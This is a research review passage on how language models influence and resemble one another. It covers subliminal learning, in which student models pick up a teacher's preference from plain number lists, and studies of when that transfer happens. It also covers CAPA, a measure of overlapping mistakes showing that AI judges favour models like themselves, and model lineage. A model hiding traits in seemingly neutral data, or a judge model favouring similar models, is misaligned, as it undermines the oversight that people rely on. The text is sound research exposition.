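Models with a common origin can also influence one another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training.

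*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher has a second set of "ghost" outputs that nobody trains. As it learns the digits, its inner layers change, which also changes its ghost outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the ghost outputs, on inputs of pure noise. The student acquires some ability to recognise digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

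A short derivation shows why the common start matters. Suppose both networks start from the same weights and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, calculated at the common start on the inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, its gradient is −JᵀJΔ, and one step with learning rate η changes its weights by

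ηJᵀJΔ.

The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|².

A square is never negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies.

The student also acquires the trait. If the teacher acquired it through a small gradient step, that step, Δ, points in the direction that reduces the trait's loss fastest. Any small step the student takes with a positive component along Δ also reduces that loss, even though the student's training never computes it.

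The two-weight network shows what happens without a common start. Suppose a student learns to copy the teacher's output ab, and the trait is the value of a, which plays no part in the student's loss except through ab. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step gives:

| Network | a | b | Output ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before its training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher after its training | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
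| Student that started at (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Student that started at (−1, −1) | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.21 |

Both students began with an output of 1 and now nearly match the teacher's 1.2. But *a* rose in the student that shared the teacher's starting point and fell in the other.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step near the common starting point. Later steps might lead elsewhere, and a teacher that has moved far from that point can be harder to follow. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on the digit task with 100 seeds. It presents evidence that the student's steps stay aligned with the trait and that this alignment helps pass the trait on.

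### Does the trait need a common start?

The derivation shows that shared starting weights help a trait transfer from teacher to student, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Cloud and colleagues failed to transfer traits between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must be, because the student has to link the same patterns of numbers to the same traits as the teacher does.

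Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained teacher models to prefer a particular animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how many percentage points those students typically exceeded their own controls. "Data" means the order of the text for the Pythia models and the choice of text for the OLMo models.

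| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest when teacher and student were the same model, but it exceeded chance in every row. Shared starting weights made a clear difference in Pythia but no apparent difference in OLMo. The trait also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

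Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models to separate the effects of starting weights from those of data. They found that a set of Pythia models released as having different starting weights did not actually have them.

Traits may transfer between unrelated models because the teacher's preference changes how often it writes each number. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, which removed any pattern in their order. Students of Pythia models still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but students of OLMo models acquired only 5–36%. If different runs learn similar associations between numbers and animals, these frequencies could carry a trait between models that don't share a starting point.

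How easily a trait passes also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues found that it passed when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer with full training in three models, or with plain SGD. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training and plain SGD together in a Pythia model of 160 million weights, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. The earlier failures therefore don't show that transfer depends on LoRA, although it may be harder to produce without LoRA in larger models.

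Subliminal learning is thus an imperfect test of whether two models are related. Strong transfer suggests a common origin, but some transfer also occurs between unrelated models. Transfer can differ even between two checkpoints of one run. In one Pythia run, the checkpoint at step 85,000 passed on a preference better than it acquired one.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different histories matter less if they lead to the same behaviour. Models trained with different seeds answer many questions differently, but they could still disagree less often than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of whether models make the same mistakes. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how accurate the two models are.

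Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. If their answers are otherwise unrelated, both will choose the right answer 49% of the time (0.7²) and the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3²/3), so chance agreement is 52%. If the observed agreement is 64%, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones with the same accuracy.

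Observed agreement also uses probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. Two models that narrowly prefer different options therefore count as more alike than two that firmly prefer different ones.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. This finding fits Huh and colleagues' claim that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways, but it concerns the models' answers rather than their internal activity.

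Similar mistakes matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

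This is evidence against treating models from different companies as independent sources of evidence. The models may still behave differently, since a CAPA score can be well above 0 and still far below 1.

### The same metaphor from many models

Because multiple-choice tests leave little room for individual style, Jiang and colleagues studied open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They concluded that a language model's answers are repetitive and resemble those of other models. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

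Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. Many other images, such as glaciers and candles, were rarer. Some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many less common ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

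Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 if the texts are very alike. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which are typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8.

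Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected metaphors from humans, so nobody knows how this compares with people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers, so a model's default answer shows only part of its range.

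Some models also showed signs of distinct behaviour. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and most of these answers came from only five of the 15 models. The study can't show whether the seed contributed to this tendency, since the models also differed in their data, size and post-training.

### Copies and descendants

How many individuals there are depends on which criterion one uses and which models one compares.

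| Models compared | History | Signature | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same weights | The same | The same | The same in the same context, apart from chance |
| A model and its fine-tuned descendant | The same until fine-tuning | Usually still related | Similar or very different |
| Two runs with different seeds | Separate | Different | Similar scores, but different answers to some questions |
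| Capable models from different developers | Separate | Different | Different, but with overlapping mistakes |

Copies of the same weights count as one individual by all three criteria, even if their conversations differ completely. Unlike a mouse's experiences, which change its brain, an ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. One could still call each conversation a separate individual because it has its own course of events. For safety testing, counting by weights is more useful, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

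Testers have to compare copies in the same context. One of Nief and colleagues' student models had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the opening instructions used in its training, and in 13% without them. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour does not make it two individuals.

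Fine-tuning creates a new branch with its own weights. The descendants of one pretrained model form a fairly literal lineage, since they share a history up to the point where they split, and methods like SeedPrints can often detect the relationship. Descendants can also inherit behaviour. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models with the same pretrained base had similar cognitive biases. Lu and colleagues' copies of OLMo all came from one checkpoint, but some lost far more of their refusals than others in later training. Identifying a model's ancestor is therefore not enough to predict how that model will behave.

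The comparison with a family tree fails when developers merge the weights of several models, because the result has more than one parent. A model can also inherit behaviour without inheriting weights, as when Tang and colleagues' student models acquired preferences from teacher models with a different architecture. A record of a model's ancestry would therefore have to include both the models that supplied its weights and those that produced its training data.
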